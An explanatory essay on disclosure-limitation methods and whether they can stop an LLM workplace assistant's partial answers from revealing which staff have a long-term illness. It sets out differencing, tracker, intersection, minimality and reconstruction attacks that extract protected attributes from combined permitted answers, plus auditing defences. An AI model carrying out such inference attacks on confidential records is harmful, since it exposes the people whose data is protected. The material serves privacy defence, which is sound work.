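# Can suppression, generalisation and k-anonymity keep an LLM agent's partial answers from revealing protected attributes?

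## How disclosure limitation works, and what an agent's partial answers are

Disclosure limitation is the set of methods statistical offices use to publish results from confidential data without revealing facts about individuals. The methods were first developed for printed tables. Before publishing a table, a census office might withhold a very small count or give ages in ten-year bands. Employers and public bodies now face a similar task with assistants built on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in reply to text. Suppose an employer lets such an assistant discuss staff absences with managers so that they can plan cover, but forbids it to reveal who has a long-term illness. The assistant can read the absence records and has to hold something back in many replies. The question is whether the statisticians' methods can keep the illnesses secret when managers can keep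 asking questions.

### A company of twelve

A small company with twelve staff can illustrate all of the methods. Five people work in Department A. Ruth is the only one of them over 60, and she and one colleague there have a long-term illness. The other seven people work in Department B, where one person has a long-term illness.

| Group | People | With a long-term illness |
|---|---|---|
| Department A, over 60 (Ruth) | 1 | 1 |
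| Department A, 60 or under | 4 | 1 |
| Department B | 7 | 1 |
| Whole company | 12 | 3 |

The assistant may give a count only if the question covers three or more people, whatever the count is. If a manager asks how many people in Department A have a long-term illness, the assistant answers two, because the question covers five people. If the manager asks the same about people over 60 in Department A, the assistant gives no count, because the question covers only Ruth.

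Long-term illness is the protected attribute here, the fact about a person that the recipient must not learn. *ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, calls this a "sensitive attribute" and explains that a hospital may disclose that it has cancer patients but must keep secret which patients they are. Similarly, managers may know that three of the twelve staff are ill, but not which three.

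Department and age are quasi-identifiers, attributes that help single out a person when combined. Department alone leaves five candidates, and adding age leaves only Ruth. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) credits the term to Tore Dalenius and reports that ZIP code, sex and date of birth probably made 87% of the US population unique. Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars to compare with medical data on state employees that the state's insurance commission believed to be anonymous. Six voters shared the birth date of the governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code.

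Linking a record to a named person in this way is identity disclosure. Attribute disclosure means learning a person's protected attribute, whether or not anyone has located their record. The two often occur together. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an area of 184 people in the 2001 UK census with only one man aged 85 or over. Another table broke the residents down by health, and without disclosure control any neighbour could have learned from it that he had poor health and a limiting long-term illness.

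Attribute disclosure can also happen without identity disclosure. *A-COMPASS* (Tagliavia and Ghilezan, 2026) gives a table of household electricity use in which two rows fit a 36-year-old from a certain town. Nobody can tell which row belongs to that person, but both show 4,800 kilowatt-hours a year, so the person's electricity use is revealed anyway. In the company, attribute disclosure is the only problem, because managers already know who Ruth is and can learn a protected attribute without seeing a record.

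### Suppression and generalisation

Suppression means withholding a value, a table cell or a sentence. In a table of Department A's employees by age, the company would leave the count for people over 60 blank. Readers can sometimes work out a missing count from the totals, so statistical offices also withhold other cells. This is called complementary suppression.

Generalisation, which US statistical agencies call coarsening, replaces a value with a broader true one, such as a city with its state or a state with its country. *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (Samarati and Sweeney, 1998) arranged such steps into formal hierarchies. The ZIP code 02139 becomes 02130 and then 02100. "Divorced" becomes "once married" and then "not released", so suppressing a value amounts to generalising it all the way. Samarati and Sweeney also wanted the coarsening to be minimal, meaning no greater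 than the protection needs.

How far up the hierarchy the company must generalise depends on who else is in the data. If it replaces Ruth's exact age with "over 60", Ruth is still the only such person in Department A. Ruth shares a group with others only if the company removes age altogether, which creates a group of five.

Both methods keep the released data true. Hundepool and colleagues class them as non-perturbative, unlike perturbative methods, which deliberately introduce errors. Samarati and Sweeney preferred them because much research needs each record to be accurate, and adding noise or swapping values between records makes records inaccurate. The employer has a similar reason to prefer them, because an assistant that gives managers slightly wrong absence figures is a poor tool for planning cover.

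### k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness

An office that uses suppression and generalisation needs a way to tell when it has done enough, and Samarati and Sweeney proposed k-anonymity as a test. A table is k-anonymous if at least k records share every combination of quasi-identifier values that appears in it. Suppose the company releases one row per person, without names, giving department, age band and illness. Ruth's combination of department and age band occurs once, so the table is only 1-anonymous. If the company drops the age column, one department has five rows and the other has seven, so the table is 5-anonymous. Someone who knows Ruth's age and department can then narrow her record down only to five rows.

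This protection assumes that the company has listed the right quasi-identifiers. In their 1998 paper, Samarati and Sweeney ideally wanted every released combination to match at least k people in the outside world, but checking that would mean linking the release with all outside data, which they called "obviously an impossible task". They therefore applied the condition to the released table itself and assumed that the data holder had recognised every attribute that could be used for linking. Such attributes are easy to miss in absence records. If a colleague remembers that Ruth was away on the first three Tuesdays in March, the dates of absence are a quasi-identifier too.

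Even with the right list, k-anonymity doesn't protect people in a group whose members all have the same protected attribute. Machanavajjhala and colleagues constructed a table of twelve hospital patients in three groups of four. Bob is 31 and lives in ZIP code 13053, so he must be in a group where all four patients have cancer. A neighbour who knows his age and address learns his diagnosis without identifying his row. The researchers roughly calculated that a 5-anonymous table of 60,000 people would expose about 740 of them in this way if the protected attribute had three possible values and was unrelated to the other columns.

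Their remedy, l-diversity, adds the requirement that each group contain at least l "well-represented" values of the protected attribute. On the simplest reading this means l different values. Department A passes for l = 2, since it contains both ill and healthy people. If all five were ill, the table would still be 5-anonymous and Ruth's illness would be plain to everyone. A stricter version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. If p(s) is the share of the group with value s, the group must satisfy

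−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log l.

For a yes-or-no attribute and l = 2, a group meets the condition only if it is split exactly evenly. Department A has two ill and three healthy people, so it narrowly misses, with an entropy of 0.673 against the required 0.693 (in natural logarithms). Because only a quarter of the company is ill, no grouping of the twelve people could satisfy the condition in every group.

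*t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) showed that l-diversity can be too strict for some groups of records and too lax for others. In its example, 1% of 10,000 people have tested positive for a virus. A group containing only negative results fails 2-diversity, though hardly anyone minds being known as negative. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results passes every version of 2-diversity, yet each member now looks 50% likely to be positive instead of 1%. A group can also pass when its values differ but are closely related. If its members have gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, the group is 3-diverse, but anyone who knows a person is in it learns that they have a stomach complaint.

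t-closeness compares each group with the whole table. If P is the distribution of the protected attribute in the group and Q its distribution in the whole table, the distance between P and Q must be at most t. Li and colleagues chose the Earth Mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where shifting probability between similar values takes less work than shifting it between dissimilar ones. In Department A 40% are ill, against 25% in the company, and for a yes-or-no attribute the distance is simply the difference, 0.15. For Department B it is about 0.11. The table therefore satisfies t-closeness for any t of 0.15 or more. The company-wide 25% does not count as a leak. Anyone who releases the table at all, Li and colleagues reason, intends to release the overall distribution, and the test limits only what a reader learns beyond it about particular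 people.

### Dalenius's goal and differential privacy

In 1977 Dalenius proposed a stricter goal than any of these tests, which was that a statistical database should reveal nothing about an individual that could not be learned without it. Dwork and Naor, in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet a natural formal version of this goal. The obstacle is side information, meaning whatever the recipient already knows. If a manager at the company knows that one of Ruth's four younger colleagues is ill and the other three are not, the manager can conclude from the permitted count of two that Ruth is ill.

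Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, promises something narrower: the output should change little in probability when one person's data change. It is a property of the procedure that produces the output, whereas k-anonymity and its successors are properties of a table. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible outputs,

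Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, any given answer is at most about 1.65 times as likely if Ruth is ill as if she is well, and vice versa. For a count, the standard procedure adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.5, that noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8, which is more than the true count of two in Department A. Errors of that size matter little in a national census, but they would make the answer nearly worthless in a department of five. The guarantee is still useful to an organisation that must answer many questions, because the privacy loss from successive answers adds up in a known way and the organisation can set a budget for it.

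### What changes when an agent gives the answers

An LLM agent is a language model that repeatedly reasons about a goal, chooses an action such as a database query, and observes the outcome until the task is done. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) uses the term "data agent" for an agent whose job is to query, retrieve, combine and summarise data. The absence assistant fits that description. To answer a single question from a manager, it may query the leave database, open some emails, work out a figure and write two sentences.

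Those two sentences will often be a partial answer, a reply that deliberately leaves out something the agent knows or states it more coarsely. If asked why Ruth was away in March, the assistant can decline to discuss reasons for absence, which is suppression. It can also reply that Ruth was on approved leave, which is generalisation, along a hierarchy that runs from the diagnosis through "long-term illness" and "medical leave" to "leave". The census office uses the same two techniques, but in very different conditions. Lahjouji and Colaco note that the classical privacy methods assumed data at rest and one-shot releases.

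A census office can check a finished table as a whole and publish the same version to everybody, but the assistant has to answer each question without knowing what will come next. Statisticians have met part of this problem before. Hundepool and colleagues list "dynamic databases", to which users submit queries for sums or averages, as a separate branch of the field, where the aim is that successive answers should not allow anyone to infer facts about individuals. But every answer from such a database is a statistic calculated from a definite group of people.

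Someone questioning an agent can also adapt each question to earlier replies, while readers of a census table have only the cells that the office chose to print. A manager who hears that two people in Department A are ill can then ask about a different age range or month, and subtracting one permitted count from another can single out one person.

Free-text answers are also harder to check than tables. A table cell is either printed or blank, and a checker can count the people behind it. The sentence "Department A will need cover for regular hospital appointments until the summer" contains no count and names neither a person nor a disease, but it narrows the possibilities considerably for anyone who knows the department. Semantic leakage means revealing more detail than permitted without stating the private value. The tests described above cannot catch it until somebody has decided which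 value a sentence expresses, and at which level of the hierarchy.

The sources are just as unstructured. k-anonymity assumes a table whose columns someone has sorted into quasi-identifiers, protected attributes and the rest. Nobody has done this for the emails and sick notes that the assistant reads, where "the one who retires next year" may identify Ruth as surely as her age would. Such files usually have no access rules of their own either, as Lahjouji and Colaco point out, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it.

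Outside knowledge can also defeat the protections on published tables, but the people who question a workplace assistant are colleagues, who know where others sit, roughly how old they are and who missed which meeting. The employer cannot list all this knowledge in advance and has to treat it as unlimited. Some outside knowledge helps people infer the protected attribute directly. In the table of twelve patients, Umeko, a 21-year-old Japanese woman, belongs to a group with two diagnoses, heart disease and viral infection, so the group satisfies the simple form of 2-diversity. But an acquaintance who knows that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people can be almost certain that Umeko has the infection.

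Lahjouji and Colaco take a still broader view of the problem. An agent can leak information through the queries it issues, the arguments it passes to other software and the notes it writes to memory, and a note from one manager's session may surface in another's. Checking only the final reply can therefore miss leaks, although suppression and generalisation apply most obviously there.

### What it would mean to govern such an agent

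To govern the assistant's answers, a method must supply a rule that a person or program can apply to each answer before it goes out, using only the question, the records and the replies already given. The rule must also protect the answers in combination, so that a manager who collects a whole series of replies that each pass it, including replies to colleagues, still cannot work out who has a long-term illness. No rule can undo what managers already know, so the fair test is how much the replies add to that knowledge.

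The group-of-three rule is easy to apply to each count, but whether it still protects people over a series of counts needs proof. k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness are harder to apply because they test a whole table, and the employer would first have to decide what table a series of chat replies forms.

To avoid this in databases, Sweeney suggested anonymising the data first and answering every query from the anonymised version. The company's assistant would then work from a file with two groups, five people in Department A and seven in Department B, and would have no access to Ruth's age or diary. However many questions the managers asked, its replies could be no more detailed than that file. But the assistant could no longer tell a manager which days Ruth will be away, which was the reason for having it. New absences would also require new files, and Sweeney showed that two k-anonymous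 releases from the same records can be combined to single people out unless the later one builds on the earlier.

Differential privacy is the only one of these methods whose definition covers how privacy loss adds up over many answers. This applies to the outputs of a randomised procedure, such as a count with noise added. It is much less clear what the equivalent would be for a sentence explaining why Ruth was away in March.

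## Proofs that safe releases can combine into an unsafe one

The group-of-three rule fails after two questions. A manager asks how many people in Department A have a long-term illness, and the assistant answers two. The manager then asks how many people aged 60 or under in that department have one, and the assistant answers one. The questions cover five and four people, so both pass the rule. Only Ruth is in the first group but not the second, and 2 − 1 = 1, so Ruth has a long-term illness.

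This is differencing, subtracting one permitted result from another to get one that would not have been permitted. It can happen by accident, such as when the manager asks the second question while planning for retirements. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, explain that even innocuous statistics contain "small vestiges of the data used to compute them".

Three is also the usual minimum group size in official statistics. *Magnitude tabular data*, sdctools' guide for statistical offices, explains that in a group of two, each member can subtract their own figure from the total to learn the other's. A minimum of three prevents this, but it doesn't stop someone from subtracting one group's total from another's.

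### Trackers

One repair is to refuse questions about very large groups as well as very small ones. Without an upper limit, a manager could ask how many of the twelve staff are ill (three), then how many are ill excluding Ruth (two), and learn that Ruth is ill. In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz studied databases of n people that answer only if a group has at least k and at most n − k members. For the company, with k = 3, that allows groups of three to nine. They proved that an attacker can nearly always bypass such limits.

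The simplest method is the individual tracker, which Jan Schlorer had described earlier. The attacker takes a description that fits only the target and splits it into two parts, X and Y. If q stands for the database's answer about a group, then

q(X and Y) = q(X) − q(X and not Y).

This is the subtraction that exposed Ruth, with "works in Department A" as X and "is over 60" as Y. It works for totals as well as counts. Denning and colleagues give the example of a college department with twelve staff, where the women earn $90,000 in total and the women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000. Dodd is the only woman among the computer science professors, so she earns $15,000.

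An individual tracker exposes one person, and the attacker needs a new one for the next target. A general tracker works for everyone. It is any group with between 2k and n − 2k members, which in the company means exactly six. Suppose six of the staff are women, including Ruth, and two of the three ill people are women. A manager can ask how many people are ill in each of these groups:

| Group | People covered | Answer |
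|---|---|---|
| Women | 6 | 2 |
| Men | 6 | 1 |
| Women, plus anyone over 60 in Department A | 6 | 2 |
| Men, plus anyone over 60 in Department A | 7 | 2 |

The first two answers show that three people in the company are ill. The last two groups together contain everybody once, except Ruth, who is in both. Their answers add up to four, so Ruth has been counted twice and must be ill. To investigate someone else, the manager keeps the split between women and men and changes only the description in the last two questions. Denning and colleagues show that six questions are always enough to work out a forbidden statistic in this way, and that two of the six can be reused for every later target.

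Raising the minimum helps less than one might expect. With k = 4 the company has no general tracker, but Denning and colleagues give another method, which uses two groups, one inside the other, and works when k is at most a third of n. With k = 5 the assistant answers only about groups of five to seven people, but the manager can add the same two receptionists from Department B to both of the original questions about Department A. The groups then have seven and six members and still differ only by Ruth. The assistant can also no longer give the figure for the whole company.

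Trackers are also easy to find. A general tracker must exist if n is at least 4k and the records distinguish at least 2k + 1 kinds of people. The company's records need to distinguish seven kinds, and department, sex and a few age bands could easily do that. In a medical database that Schlorer examined, ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Databases with records this varied are the most useful for statistics, but also the most exposed to trackers.

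These results assume exact answers, records that don't change during the attack, and a questioner who can define groups freely with "and", "or" and "not". A chat assistant meets the last condition because it lets a manager describe any group in a sentence. The attacker also needs a description that fits only one person. There are two women in computer science, so someone who knows only that Dodd is a woman in computer science can find out that one of them earns $15,000, but not whether it is Dodd.

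### Withheld cells in a table

Statistical offices faced the same arithmetic problem with printed tables. Suppose a larger employer counts the staff with a long-term illness at its northern site by age: 2 are under 30, 7 are 30 to 49, and 11 are 50 or over, for a total of 20. If it publishes everything except the 2, any reader can calculate it as 20 − 7 − 11 = 2.

Complementary suppression prevents this by withholding more cells. Withholding the 7 as well would stop a reader from using the row, but the column totals would still give both figures away. The employer therefore withholds two cells in the row for the southern site too, so that the four withheld cells form a rectangle. Here letters stand for the missing values:

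| Staff with a long-term illness | Under 30 | 30 to 49 | 50 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern site | a | b | 11 | 20 |
| Southern site | c | d | 13 | 25 |
| Both sites | 10 | 11 | 24 | 45 |

The true values are a = 2, b = 7, c = 8 and d = 4. A reader can work out that a + b = 9, c + d = 12, a + c = 10 and b + d = 11, but from these totals alone, a could be any whole number from 0 to 9. For example, a = 0 gives b = 9, c = 10 and d = 2, while a = 9 gives b = 0, c = 1 and d = 11.

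One later answer removes this protection. If an assistant says that four people aged 30 to 49 at the southern site are ill, then b must be 7, c must be 8 and a must be 2. Disclosing any one of the four values reveals the other three. Cox (2009), in *Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack*, shows that the protection of such a rectangle depends on a single unknown quantity, which need not be a cell. The difference between b and d is enough, so the assistant would also reveal all four values by saying that the northern site has three more ill people aged 30 to 49 than the southern site.

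This result is a problem for a rule that checks each answer separately. The values 7, 8 and 4 are harmless in themselves, and the employer withheld them only to protect the 2. An assistant that applies a minimum to each count has no basis for refusing them unless it has been given information about the published table.

Even within one table, offices can withhold the wrong cells. Cox gives a four-by-four table in which every withheld cell shares its row and its column with at least one other withheld cell, so the pattern looks sound. The withheld cells in the top two rows add up to 19. All but one of them are the only withheld cells in the second and third columns, and these add up to 18, so the remaining cell must be 1. Cox therefore argues that offices should choose the cells by solving an optimisation problem, which guarantees that a reader cannot narrow down a protected value beyond a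 set range. Cox reports that many organisations still chose cells "by hand" or with programs that imitated the manual method.

The guarantee covers only the totals and outside knowledge that the office included in the problem. Cox points out that figures from earlier years may be enough to estimate a cell that nobody considered sensitive at the time, and an estimate of one cell in a rectangle gives an estimate of the other three.

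### Two anonymous files about the same person

k-anonymity and l-diversity control whole groups of records, so they might seem better protected against this kind of subtraction. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, showed that they have a similar weakness when two releases cover the same person.

Suppose a hospital and an occupational health service each publish an anonymised file, and the protected attribute is now the exact diagnosis. A colleague knows that Ruth has attended both places, and knows her age and postcode. In the hospital's file, these details match a group of four people whose conditions are diabetes, asthma, epilepsy and none. In the other file, they match a group of four whose conditions are diabetes, cancer, migraine and arthritis. Each file is 4-anonymous, and also 4-diverse in the simple sense, because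 the four people in every group have different diagnoses. Either file alone leaves the colleague with four possibilities. Only diabetes appears in both groups, so the two files together reveal Ruth's diagnosis.

Ganta and colleagues call this an intersection attack. It requires that the files give the protected values exactly, and that someone who knows a person's quasi-identifiers can find that person's group. It also assumes that both places recorded the same condition. If Ruth had gone to one of them about something else, the two groups might have no condition in common, or might share one that she doesn't have.

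Publishing broader diagnoses would remove the first property but can cause a different problem. If both files replaced each diagnosis with "long-term illness" or "none", nobody could learn that Ruth has diabetes. But all four people in the occupational health service's group would then be listed as having a "long-term illness", so that service's file alone would reveal that Ruth has one.

To measure how often intersection attacks succeed, Ganta and colleagues took two sets of census records and drew two overlapping samples from each, with 5,000 people in both. They anonymised the samples separately, with occupation as the protected attribute. With a minimum group size of five, the attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one set and about 60% in the other. In the second set, it narrowed the occupation to at most four possibilities for about 95%. Larger groups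 reduced the risk. Adding l-diversity or t-closeness also reduced it but did not remove it, since two varied lists of occupations can still have only one in common. The added protection also made the data much coarser. In the second set, the average group had 45 people under k-anonymity with k = 10, close to 450 once l-diversity with l = 5 was added, and close to 1,300 with t-closeness at t = 0.4.

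Ganta and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in the original methods, which were not designed for several independent releases. An agent, however, normally makes several releases. If it lists the illnesses in a department for one manager and the illnesses in an age band for another, an attacker can intersect the two lists in the same way. Differential privacy withstands such combinations, and Ganta and colleagues prove that two relaxed versions of it do too, whatever else the attacker knows.

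### Working backwards from the rule

Sometimes a single release is enough to reveal a protected attribute, if the attacker knows how the publisher decided what to hide. Samarati and Sweeney wanted data to be generalised no more than necessary, and most later methods follow the same principle. Wong, Fu and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this principle in *Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing* (2007).

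The example has seven patients, two of whom have HIV. Andre and Kim were born in November 1930 and the other five in December. The publisher requires that no more than half of any group have HIV, and it merges groups only when one of them breaks this rule. It publishes a single group of seven, born in "November or December", with two cases of HIV. Each patient appears to have a two-in-seven chance of having HIV.

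An attacker who knows the rule and everyone's birth month can infer more. The publisher merged the groups, so one of them must have broken the rule. It cannot have been the December group, because even two cases among five people would be less than half. So it was the November group, and a group of two breaks the rule only if both members have HIV, which means Andre and Kim both have it.

The same reasoning weakens the protection of the withheld cells in the table above. If readers know that the employer withholds every 1 and 2, and withholds other cells only to protect those small values, they can infer that at least one of the four missing values is 1 or 2. None of the four would be that small if a were 3, 4, 5 or 6, so readers can rule out those values, which leaves six of the ten possibilities.

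An assistant can make this mistake in plain language by saying "on holiday" when someone is on holiday but "on leave" when someone is ill. Managers will soon understand what "on leave" means. The broader term protects sick staff only if the assistant also uses it for everyone else who is away. Wong and colleagues apply the same idea in their remedy, which begins with k-anonymity. K-anonymity forms groups without using the protected values, so the choice of groups reveals nothing about them. The company's group-of-three rule has the same advantage, because it depends on how many people a question covers, not on how many of them are ill.

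Generalising more than necessary is not enough to prevent disclosure. In *Transparent Anonymization*, Xiao, Tao and Koudas (2010) constructed an artificial algorithm that outputs a certain table only when it receives one particular set of records. The table satisfies 2-diversity and is coarser than it needs to be, but anyone who knows the algorithm can identify the original records from it. They also proposed a stricter form of l-diversity that assumes the attacker knows the whole procedure, and gave three algorithms that satisfy it.

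It is less clear how serious the minimality attack is in practice. Cormode, Li and colleagues (2010) found in *Minimizing minimality and maximizing utility* that a large class of algorithms is immune to it. Even against an algorithm they chose for its weakness, the attack raised the attacker's confidence by at most a small constant factor, and that confidence stayed low in their experiments. The minimality attack is therefore easier to prevent by design than differencing, because an employer can choose a procedure that ignores the protected values but cannot stop managers from subtracting one answer from another.

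### Rebuilding a database from inexact answers

Subtraction and tracker attacks need exact answers, so an obvious defence is to add a small error to every answer. In *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved that small errors do not protect a database that answers enough questions. In their model, a database holds one bit for each of n people, such as 1 for ill and 0 for well. The attacker can ask how many people in any set are ill, and each answer may be wrong by at most E.

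An attacker who can ask about every possible set of people can search for any assignment of illnesses that agrees with all the answers to within E. At least one exists, because the true database fits. Some people may be ill but listed as healthy in the attacker's version. The true count of ill people in this set is its full size, and the count in the attacker's version is zero. Both are within E of the same answer, so the set has at most 2E members. The same limit applies to healthy people whom the attacker's version lists as ill, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4E people. In a database of 10,000 people with errors of up to 50 in each answer, the attacker is right about at least 98% of the people.

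Asking about every set would take 2^n questions, which is impractical for any sizeable database. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) describes this version as an extreme case of marginal practical relevance. The better-known version needs far fewer questions. As *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) restates it, on the order of n log² n questions are enough to rebuild all but a vanishing share of the database, as long as the errors grow more slowly than √n. For 10,000 people, ignoring constant factors, that means errors well below 100 and about a million questions, which no manager would type but a program could send.

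Occasionally giving a wildly wrong answer does not solve the problem either. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* also describes a later attack that works even if almost half of the answers are arbitrarily wrong, and an efficient version that works even if nearly a quarter are. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) shows that such attacks are not just theoretical by running one against Diffix, a system that adds noise to its answers to database queries.

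The theorem guarantees very little for a company of twelve. If each count could be wrong by one, the argument above would allow the attacker to be wrong about up to four people, while someone who guessed that everybody was well would be wrong about only three. Small errors can therefore protect a small group better than the theorem might suggest, but they also distort its counts more. A manager told that two people in Department A are ill would have to allow for anything from one to three.

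### What the proofs leave open

These proofs all show that some permitted releases reveal a protected attribute. They therefore rule out a general guarantee that replies are safe together if each one passes a test of group size, k-anonymity or l-diversity.

A real series of answers does not necessarily leak. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that many different databases may be compatible with the same set of statistics, so an attacker cannot always tell which one is real. Suppose managers ask only how many people are ill in each department. There are ten ways to choose two ill people from the five in Department A and seven ways to choose one from Department B, so 70 combinations fit the answers. Ruth is ill in 28 of them, or 40%. If a manager then learns that exactly one of the four younger people in Department A is ill, only those 28 combinations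 remain, so Ruth must be ill.

Managers of a small company who ask questions without a plan may stop well short of that point, but the employer cannot rely on this because the managers choose the questions. Checking only the latest answer does not help, since "one" is a harmless reply to somebody who has not heard "two". Ordinary access rules have the same limitation, and *Secure Databases* (1979) concluded that access controls were the wrong tool for this problem because they kept no history of the information already given out.

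### Using the same groups for every answer

Differencing, trackers, intersection and reconstruction all need groups that overlap without being identical. An organisation can prevent such overlaps by dividing people into fixed groups once and answering every question from those groups' totals. Denning and colleagues mention this option in their conclusion and accept that even clever questions could then isolate a whole group but not one person's record.

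This works for the same reason as Sweeney's suggestion to answer every query from an anonymised file. If the company's fixed groups are its two departments, no series of questions can reveal more than the two totals, even if the managers share their answers.

An office that publishes every table it will ever draw from a set of records in one planned release has a similar advantage. It can choose the withheld cells for all the tables together, using the kind of optimisation that Cox recommends. Planning also helps an office that adds noise instead. The amount of noise has to grow with the number of results, but *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* explains that a constant amount can be enough if that number is fixed in advance.

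The reply is correct, but it depends on conditions that will be hard for a workplace assistant to meet. Each group's total must be safe on its own. Fixed groups stop anyone from learning more by combining answers, but they cannot protect a group whose members are all ill, or a person when a manager already knows their colleagues' health. The employer must also choose the groups without regard to who is ill, or the choice may reveal something, as it did with Andre and Kim.

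Changes in the records are a bigger problem. Suppose Ruth retires at the end of March and nothing else changes. In March the assistant says that two of the five people in Department A are ill, and in April it says that one of the four is. Although the departments are grouped as before, comparing the two answers reveals that Ruth was ill. Someone who falls ill in a week when nothing else changes is exposed in the same way when the count rises by one. The company could update its figures only once a year, which would usually mix several changes together, but managers arranging cover for next week would have little use for figures that old.

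The fixed groups must also apply to everything anyone says about the records. One exact figure from a personnel report could undo their protection, and so could a remark by the assistant that only one of the younger people in Department A has been ill for a long time. An assistant that can read the individual records may make such a remark even if its instructions mention only departments. The employer can prevent this by giving the assistant only the group totals, but it still could not control what a hospital or an insurer publishes.

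Finally, fixed groups limit what managers can ask. With at least three people in each, the company can have no more than four groups. It can report illness by department or by some other division, but not by both department and age, because combining them puts Ruth in a group of her own. This limit may be acceptable for a yearly report on staff health. If managers need answers to unplanned questions, the company has to let the groups vary and check each new question against the answers already given, which is known as query auditing.

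## Keeping a record of answers: auditing, refusals and privacy budgets in theory

Query auditing could have stopped the manager from using two permitted questions to expose Ruth. A program called an auditor stores every question and answer. Before the assistant replies to a new question, the auditor checks whether the reply, combined with all the earlier ones, would determine somebody's protected attribute. If it would, the auditor refuses the question. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish this online auditing from offline auditing, which runs the same check on answers that users already have. With offline auditing, the employer could learn that a manager had exposed Ruth but could not prevent it.

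### Checking a new question against the old answers

Managers at the company of twelve already know that three people have a long-term illness. The auditor therefore starts with 220 possibilities, one for each way to choose three people from twelve. Suppose the employer objects only if managers learn that a particular person is ill, not if they learn that a particular person is well.

A manager asks how many people in Department A are ill. The true answer, two, leaves the 70 possibilities counted earlier. No single person is ill in all of them, so the assistant gives the answer. The manager then asks how many of the four younger people in the department are ill. The true answer, one, would leave only 28 possibilities, and Ruth is ill in all of them, so the auditor refuses the question.

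Sometimes the auditor must refuse a question to protect somebody the question doesn't cover. Shmatikov gives an example with maximum values, adapted here to days of absence. If the assistant has already said that the longest absence among Ann and Bob was nine days, and now says that the longest among Ann and Carl was four, Ann was away for at most four days, so Bob must have been away for nine.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

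The auditor kept the count of one from the manager, but the refusal reveals just as much. If Ruth were well, both ill people in Department A would be among the four younger ones, and the assistant would have answered "two", because that answer shows only that Ruth is well. It refuses only if Ruth is ill, so a manager who knows the rule can infer her illness from the refusal.

Refusals can also reveal information when the queries ask for maximum values. Suppose a manager knows that the largest of three numbers a, b and c is 9, and asks for the largest of a and b. If the answer is 9, it does not reveal c. If it is less than 9, c must be 9. If an auditor refuses only in the second case, the refusal reveals that c is 9.

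A refusal can also become informative later. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, three values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a value to within 1. A user asks for the sum of the first two values, and the auditor refuses. It would refuse only if both values were at most 1 or both at least 99, since any other sum would leave each value a range wider than 1. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third values and is told it is 50. An auditor that ignores its own refusals would consider this answer safe. But a sum of 50 rules out a second value of 99 or more, so the first two values must both be between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50.

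An assistant makes this mistake if it declines only when the true answer is sensitive. Suppose a manager asks about each member of Department A in turn, and the assistant replies "no, she doesn't have a long-term illness" about the healthy ones and "I can't discuss that" about the others. After five questions, the manager can identify both people who are ill, even though the assistant has followed an instruction never to say that someone is ill. To protect them, the assistant would have to decline the question for everybody.

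### Deciding without looking at the answer

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, generalised this remedy. A simulatable auditor decides whether to answer using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, without looking at the true answer to the new question. Anyone who has seen the conversation so far could run the same procedure and predict the decision, so they learn nothing new from a refusal.

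The auditor checks every answer that is still possible and refuses if any would reveal a protected value. When the manager asks about the four younger people in Department A, the answer could be one or two, and "one" would expose Ruth, so the auditor refuses whether or not she is ill. In the example with three numbers, it refuses to give the larger of a and b even if a is 9.

However, the auditor refuses many harmless questions. Ruth is well in 42 of the 70 possibilities that remain after the first answer, and in all 42 the auditor refuses a count that would have exposed nobody. It is even stricter about small groups. Before answering any questions, it must refuse to count the ill people in any group of three, because all three might be ill.

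How much the auditor must refuse also depends on what the employer chooses to protect. If managers must not learn that a person is well either, the auditor has to refuse the first question about Department A, since the answer might have been zero. It also has to refuse every other count in the company that managers don't already know.

For some questions, simulatable auditing requires no extra refusals. Suppose managers ask for total days of sick leave instead of numbers of ill people. The auditor can write each question as a row of ones and zeros showing whom it covers. If Ruth is listed first, the question about all five people in Department A is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the question about the younger four is (0, 1, 1, 1, 1). Subtracting the second row from the first gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so subtracting the answers would give Ruth's own total. The auditor refuses a question if its row can be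 combined with earlier rows to produce a row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. This calculation uses only the questions, so a refusal cannot reveal the totals.

With twelve people, the auditor can allow at most eleven totals that do not follow from one another, because a twelfth would determine everybody's sick leave. A larger database allows more totals, and Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) found in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* that an auditor of sums over a large database need not refuse often. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a method for users who mix sums with maxima, minima and other statistics. This method is also designed so that refusals disclose nothing.

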